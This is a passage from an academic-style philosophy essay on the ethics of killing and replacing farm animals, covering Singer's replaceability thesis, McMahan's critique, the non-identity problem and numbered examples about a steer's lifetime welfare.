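Heikkinen first shows that the defence covers less than it seems to. Dairy cows usually first give birth at about two and produce milk until they are between four and six. Demand for milk can therefore affect cows that already exist, because farmers respond by making them pregnant again. If Podgorski is right, vegetarians who give up meat but keep eating cheese are giving up the wrong food. Demand for beef raises a similar problem, because it may lead the farmer to breed the steer's mother again. The defence also leaves shoppers with duties to animals that are already alive, so someone might be permitted to buy a sausage roll and still be obliged to vote for a ban on slaughter.

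Heikkinen then gives three reasons for rejecting the defence altogether. The first is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. A country must choose between cutting its carbon emissions, at a modest cost to people now alive, and carrying on much as before. The choice will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations different people will exist. If carrying on leaves future people with lives that are poorer but still worth living, it makes none of them worse off. Anyone who thinks that an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off must then accept that carrying on is not wrong.

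Podgorski is willing to accept this kind of result, but Heikkinen thinks it is far too much to accept. Podgorski could also say that wrecking the climate is wrong for impersonal reasons, because it makes the world worse, and still hold that buying beef harms no steer. But then he could not show that buying beef is permissible just by showing that it leaves nobody worse off.

Heikkinen's second objection uses a case without a farmer. You order a chicken online, and a machine prints a fertilised egg. The chicken grows so fast that it has various health problems, but its life is just worth living, and after a few weeks its heart stops as planned. Robots deliver the meat. The diner's defence implies that nobody has done anything wrong, yet Heikkinen expects most readers to feel uneasy, and suspects that the original defence appeals to us partly because we can blame farmers. But the unease may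 be a reaction to the birds' poor health rather than to the practice. McMahan's contented animals also die on schedule without anyone killing them, and he found little to object to in that case.

The third objection is the most serious. Suppose we could breed children with painful diseases who live in a pleasant, well-run nursery, die naturally at seven and leave kidneys that save other people's lives. Their lives are worth living, and nobody could have given these particular children better ones. If only harm to individuals matters, breeding them would be permissible. We might even have to do it, because the patients who need kidneys could complain if we refused.

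Podgorski might point out that Theodore's birth is only a side effect of buying chocolate, while the farm exists to use the children. Heikkinen answers that if this difference explains why the farm is wrong, and if animals have the same moral status as people, then it also counts heavily against meat. A shopper could reply that the pig on her plate was already dead and that Dickey was only a side effect of buying it. But the trade exists to supply people like her, and the next customer will eat Dickey. She could still say that using animals is less serious than using people, but she would then have to give up the claim of equal status that made Podgorski's defence unusual, and explain what makes people different.

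### What the farmer can take credit for

The steer's case raises three questions: whether its life was good for it, what it lost by being killed, and whether the farmer can count the good in its life against that loss. The answers depend on different accounts of a life's value.

| Claim | What it requires | Figure for the steer |
|---|---|---|
| The steer's life was good for it | A balance of good and bad, and a zero point | +15 |
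| Breeding the steer gave it something good | Benefits that need not be better than an alternative, or a comparison with never existing | +15 |
| Killing the steer harmed it | A comparison with the longer life | a loss of 75, or a stake of 15 if its ties to its future are weak |
| Buying the beef did not harm the steer | A life no worse than none, and no other way for the buyer to bring the steer into existence | any value from 0 up |

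A critic of the farmer can accept that the steer's two years were good. She needs to claim only that a longer life would have been better for it. A defender who denies this, as Velleman does when he says that a cow's good moments don't add up, doesn't need the logic of the larder, because on that view the killing took nothing from the steer that its good life would have to make up for.

A defender who accepts that the steer lost 75 units has a harder task. When the farmer decides whether to kill it at two, the steer has already had its 15 units. If he kills it, its life is worth 15, and if he spares it, its life will be worth 15 + 75 = 90. The 15 is part of both totals, so it can't be a reason for either choice. The same is true if weak ties to the future reduce the steer's stake in living on to 15, because the good it has already had doesn't make its remaining years less worth having.

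The farmer can take credit for the 15 units when we judge his decision to breed the steer. Even then, breeding it and letting it live would have been better for it. If he could not afford that, his choice was between a short good life for the steer and no life, and he could reasonably say that breeding it did it no wrong. Two years later he has a different choice, whether to kill the steer, and killing it would deprive it of ten more years of life.

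## Whether a new life makes up for one that is ended

The steer's own two good years can't justify killing it, but the farmer can also reply that a calf will take its place. Peter Singer developed this defence in *Practical Ethics* (first published in 1979). His replaceability thesis concerns animals that are conscious but not aware of themselves as existing over time. He argued that it can be permissible to kill such an animal painlessly if the killer also creates another whose life will contain at least as much good as the rest of the first one's life would have.

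Leslie Stephen's remark about the pig and the demand for bacon can also support this argument. In the chapter *Taking Life*, Singer (2011) takes Stephen to mean that the benefit meat eaters give to the next pig makes up for what they take from the one they eat.

### Six steers in place of one

Whether a new life makes up for one that is ended depends on whose good counts. Utilitarians, who think we should produce as much good as possible, disagree about that. On the total view, we can increase the total either by improving existing lives or by adding new ones. On the prior-existence view, we should count only individuals who already exist or will exist whatever we decide.

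Suppose the farm has room for one steer at a time. If the farmer spares the first steer, it lives for 12 years and gets 90 units. If he instead kills each steer at two and replaces it, six steers live there over the same 12 years and get 15 units each, which also comes to 90. The first steer loses 75 units, and the next five get 75 between them. One successor makes up only a fifth of the loss, so it takes all five to make up the whole. On the total view, the two plans are equally good for the animals, and the extra beef is a reason to prefer killing.

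The totals match only if slaughter is painless. If each steer suffers 3 units of distress on its last day, the six short lives total 72, which is less than the total for one steer that dies peacefully at age 12.

The steer's future pleasures would have been good for the steer, so they have personal value as well as making the world better. A new calf can make up for their loss only if the farmer's sole reason to preserve them is that they make the world better, because creating a calf can't fulfil a duty he owed to the steer. Singer accepts that this is the only reason when an animal has no desires about its future. He doubts that such an animal has any more interest in living on than a merely possible animal has in coming into existence.

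Singer doesn't treat the thesis as a general justification for eating meat. It can't justify factory farming, because the animals' lives there seem to be a burden to them. If it is good to create as many happy beings as possible, we should also replace nearly all humans with a much larger number of happy mice. If there is some reason to prefer happy people to happy mice, that reason also counts against eating meat, because most land can support more people if we grow plants on it.

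Singer also thinks the thesis must apply to humans with similar minds. He imagines clones, bred as organ donors, whose minds never develop beyond a baby's and who live contentedly until surgeons kill them. Anyone who accepts replacement for steers must accept it for these clones, unless they think being human matters in itself.

### Cups and their contents

Singer says the total view treats individuals like receptacles, so that it doesn't matter if one breaks as long as we can pour its contents into another. He warns against taking this comparison too seriously, because pleasure, unlike a liquid, can't exist without somebody to feel it. Regan (1985), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, uses a similar image as an objection, in which a utilitarian cares about the sweet or bitter drink in a cup but not about the cup. Regan thinks individuals have inherent value, which doesn't depend on their happiness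 or their usefulness to others, and that all who have it have it equally. On this view, a farmer who treats a steer as a resource fails to respect its inherent value, however kindly he raises it.

Regan illustrates the objection with his Aunt Bea, a rich, sour old woman who wants to go on living. Her nephew could have her killed without getting caught and give much of her money to a children's hospital. Regan thinks a utilitarian would have to approve if the children gained enough. Nobody replaces Aunt Bea in this story, but killing a calf and replacing it may be harder to defend than her murder, because the sick children already need help, while the next calf needs nothing until the farmer breeds it.

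Chappell's *Value Receptacles* defends utilitarianism against this objection. Utilitarians can say that pleasure is good because it is good for the one who feels it. They can also hold that each person's well-being matters separately. Chappell imagines Connie, who has enough antivenom to save only one of two poison victims. If she cared only about total well-being, she would be as indifferent between them as between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks she should feel torn, because saving one person doesn't make up for losing the other.

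This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians can't care about individuals. But the farmer could care about every steer for its own sake, regret each death and still find 75 units on both sides. Chappell also suggests that death is bad partly because it thwarts a person's plans and projects, and that this could outweigh the slightly greater happiness of a substitute. That would help protect people, but not a steer with no plans.

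### Why persons are different

Persson (1995) reports in *Peter Singer on why persons are irreplaceable* that Singer at first suggested applying the total view to beings without self-awareness and the prior-existence view to those with it. Singer dropped the idea in the second edition and relied on preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible. He thinks killing a person is normally worse than killing a merely conscious animal because people have so many preferences about the future. A merely conscious animal has none, so Singer wrote that for it "birth and death cancel each other out". If a group of these animals died in their sleep and others took their place, it would make no difference from the point of view of their own awareness.

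The philosopher Lori Gruen objected that cows have preferences about the future too, and gave an example much like Bradley's of a cow walking towards some grass. Singer accepted that animals anticipate the future to different degrees, and that killing them is more wrong the more they do so. If the steer has some desires about its future, a new calf may not fully make up for its death.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted that having preferences protects even persons from being replaced. Preference utilitarians accept that other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live. If so, Hart asked, "why cannot they be outweighed by new preferences created to take their place?"

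Singer answered with the debit view, on which creating a preference enters a debit in a moral ledger and satisfying it only cancels the debit. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because we have plenty of water. We may take a walk to work up an appetite for a good dinner, but only because we already want the pleasure. If a woman's desire to live counts for 50, killing her leaves a debit of 50. If a man with an equally strong desire to live takes her place and his desire is satisfied, he adds −50 + 50 = 0, so her debit of 50 remains.

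The view would also explain why creating a miserable child is wrong but creating a happy one is not a duty. But nobody satisfies every desire, so even the best life leaves a small debit, and it seems to follow that it would have been better if none of us had been born. Singer saw this problem and imagined a universe of several billion people who have love, good work and art as great as Shakespeare's, but who die with some desires unfulfilled. He thinks this universe is obviously better than one without conscious beings. To explain why, he added a kind of value that doesn't depend on preferences and could include pleasure, friendship and knowledge.

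### Where the debit view leads

McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that this combination fails. The debit view suits desires like thirst, which matter only if we are going to stay alive, but not categorical desires, such as wanting to bring up a child. We begin life with no desires. If satisfying the ones we acquire only took us back to where we started, getting what we want would never be good for us. Unless something else were good for us, no life could have a value above zero or be worth living.

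Singer can reply that other things are also good for us, since his view now includes pleasure and friendship. But McMahan argues that this again allows new lives to make up for one that is ended. Suppose a typical new life contains 100 units of these goods and leaves 10 units of frustrated desire, so creating it adds 90. Killing a woman removes 60 units of good from her future and frustrates a desire to live that counts for 500, a loss of 560. Creating seven new people would add 630. If the goods in a new life can outweigh that person's frustrated desires, enough of these goods can also outweigh the woman's desire to live.

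Singer could avoid this by saying that no amount of these goods can outweigh a frustrated desire. But then the 10 units of frustration in each new life would outweigh the 100 units of good, and it would be wrong to create anyone. Giving this absolute priority only to the desire to live doesn't help much, because most people die wanting to live, so creating a person would nearly always create a desire to live that is later frustrated. He would need to hold that killing someone is worse than creating someone who will die, and a theory that counts only frustrated desires can't justify that.

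In his *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)* (2025), Singer wrote that McMahan "ably indicates the difficulties" of the combination. By then he had become a hedonistic utilitarian. Delon notes that persons are also replaceable on this view, though less easily, because their lives are richer and killing them has more side effects. McMahan thinks that what matters is whether a theory counts the good of individuals who will exist only if we create them, and that the change from preferences to pleasure makes no difference by itself.

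### Choices that change the number of lives

Singer's best evidence for counting this good is Derek Parfit's example of two women. One is three months pregnant and can take a harmless pill to cure a defect in the fetus. The other will have a child with the same defect if she conceives now, but can have a different, healthy child if she waits three months. Parfit thinks the two women act equally wrongly if the first doesn't take the pill and the second doesn't wait. Yet the second woman hasn't made her child worse off, because that child would not otherwise have existed (the non-identity problem). Singer concludes that we must care about the lives of people we could create, and that this brings us closer to accepting replacement.

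McMahan replies that the same number of people exist whatever each woman decides, whereas replacement changes how many animals ever live. Two animals will have lived if the farmer kills the steer and breeds a calf, but only one if he spares the steer and breeds none. To show why this matters, McMahan compares saving a twenty-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating somebody who will live to 60. Each choice adds 60 good years, but it is hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons to do both, and Parfit never claimed that we do.

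This objection removes one argument for replacement but doesn't refute the thesis. Singer also argues that if it is bad to create a miserable being, it is hard to see why it isn't good to create a happy one. McMahan agrees that we have a reason to create happy individuals, but disagrees with Singer about how strong that reason is.

### Weak interests and constraints

McMahan thinks that even an animal with no self-awareness has a weak interest in its own future. He supports this with a case from Bernard Williams. Suppose a process will destroy all your memories, beliefs and character over the next hour but leave you conscious, and then somebody will torture you. It seems rational to fear the torture, so having the same conscious mind must give you some stake in what happens to it. Killing a steer or a newborn therefore frustrates an interest of its own, which a replacement calf or baby can't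 satisfy.

McMahan accepts that other reasons can outweigh an interest this weak. Many people think that if a fetus has an incurable condition that would make the child's life short and poor, the mother has a reason to end the pregnancy and conceive another child. He thinks anyone who accepts this about a late fetus should also accept it about a premature infant that is no more developed.

He doesn't put numbers on any of this, but we can. With c as the strength of a reason to create some good, compared with a reason to give the same good to someone with a full interest in it, and K as the strength of any constraint against killing, replacement is justified when

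c × (good in the new lives) > (interest of the one who dies) + K

If the steer's ties to its future have a strength of 0.2, its interest in the 75 units it would lose counts for 15. The five steers that follow it also get 75 units, so the farmer may kill it if 75c is more than 15 + K, where c is the weight given to new lives and K is the strength of the constraint against killing. Without the constraint, c only has to be above 0.2. If c is 0.1, the new lives count for 7.5 and he should spare the steer. If c is 0.5, they count for 37.5, and only a constraint of at least 22.5 protects it. McMahan says only that the reason to create is weaker, or substantially weaker, which doesn't settle the value of c.

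Persons are much better protected, because their ties to their futures are strong. Suppose killing a twenty-year-old takes away 60 units, which count in full, and each new person would get 80. With c at 0.1, each new life counts for only 8, so one replacement would not outweigh the twenty-year-old's interest, but eight would, since together they count for 64.

This is why McMahan rejects utilitarianism and accepts constraints, which are moral limits on harming individuals even when doing so would produce more good overall. He thinks constraints apply only to individuals with a certain moral status and get stronger as that status rises with psychological capacities. If the constraint against killing a person has a weight of 1,000, the number of new people needed rises from 8 to 133. No finite weight removes the problem altogether, and McMahan believes that no constraint is absolute. He accepts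 that replacing a person could be permissible in principle in extreme conditions, but thinks it never is in practice. Pluhar (1990) examined several attempts to avoid this kind of result within utilitarianism, including one that makes room for moral rights, and concluded that utilitarians can't escape it.

The limit to practice is reassuring for persons, since almost nobody has to die so that 133 other people can be born. It gives farm animals much less protection. Selling the steer pays for the next calf, so a farmer can nearly always claim that the two can't both live, though he may mean only that keeping both would cost more than he wants to spend.

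*Against Animal Replaceability* offers utilitarians another way to deny that a new animal's life makes up for killing the old one. The new life can do so only if it is a consequence of the killing. But the farmer must also breed the new animal, and the paper argues that what results from a series of acts isn't a consequence of any one of them. This resembles the point that creating the steer and killing it are separate acts. The paper's claim seems too strict as a general rule, however. A surgeon's first cut does only harm unless she goes on to repair what is underneath, yet we let her cite the repair to justify the cut.

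### Counting only those who will exist anyway

The prior-existence view rules out replacement more simply. The five later steers exist only if the farmer kills the first one, so the good in their lives doesn't count in his decision. McMahan points out that the view's name is misleading, because the view also covers individuals who don't exist yet but will exist anyway. If another calf will be born next spring whatever the farmer does, its life counts, but it doesn't replace the steer he kills.

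Tatjana Višak has defended a view of this kind, on which we ought to make existing animals as happy as possible but have no duty to make as many happy animals as possible. The next table applies each of the main views to the steer's last ten years, which could instead go to five other steers.

| View | For sparing the steer | For replacing it | What the view assumes about a life's personal value |
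|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 75 | 75 | It counts equally whoever has it |
| Weak interests and constraints | 15 + K | 75c | It counts for more if someone already has a stake in it |
| Prior-existence view | 75 | 0 | It counts only if the individual will exist anyway |
| Inherent value | a right to respect | 0 | The individual matters apart from how good its life is |

On the prior-existence view, a later steer's life may be worth +15 to that steer, but this is no reason to create it. One can defend this with Broome's claim about never existing, but that claim applies equally to bad lives, as we saw. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a button that would create Zeke, who would suffer for 60 years without any happiness. Zeke won't exist unless you press the button, so on the prior-existence view his suffering doesn't count, and you have no reason not to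 press it. The view also can't explain why the woman in Parfit's example should wait three months. Singer and McMahan both think these problems are serious enough to reject the view.

Pummer describes a person-affecting view that avoids the result about Zeke. If you create him, he will exist and suffer, which is a reason against creating him from his point of view, but if you don't create a happy person, nobody exists to complain. This view gives the farmer no reason to create the later steers, and their lives don't make up for the first steer's loss of 75. As on Nebel's view, though, the good in a life must be able to make up for the bad in that life, or breeding any steer would be wrong.

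In later work, Višak adopts a more elaborate theory, which Sebo calls a "saturating-counterpart" view. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* sets out a theory of this kind, which pairs as many people as possible in one outcome with people in another, even if they are different people. The child whose mother didn't wait can then count as worse off than the healthy child she could have had. The steer would be paired with itself, so killing it would still make it worse off, and a calf with no partner in the other outcome couldn't make up for that.

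Shelly Kagan, writing in the same volume as Višak, prefers the total view because it treats pleasure and pain alike. On that view, Zeke's 60 years of suffering are a reason not to create him, and 60 happy years would be an equally good reason to create him. Kagan accepts that animals without future-directed interests are then replaceable. He thinks preference utilitarians can accept this without accepting that persons are replaceable too, but if they rely on the debit view to make that distinction, they face McMahan's objections.
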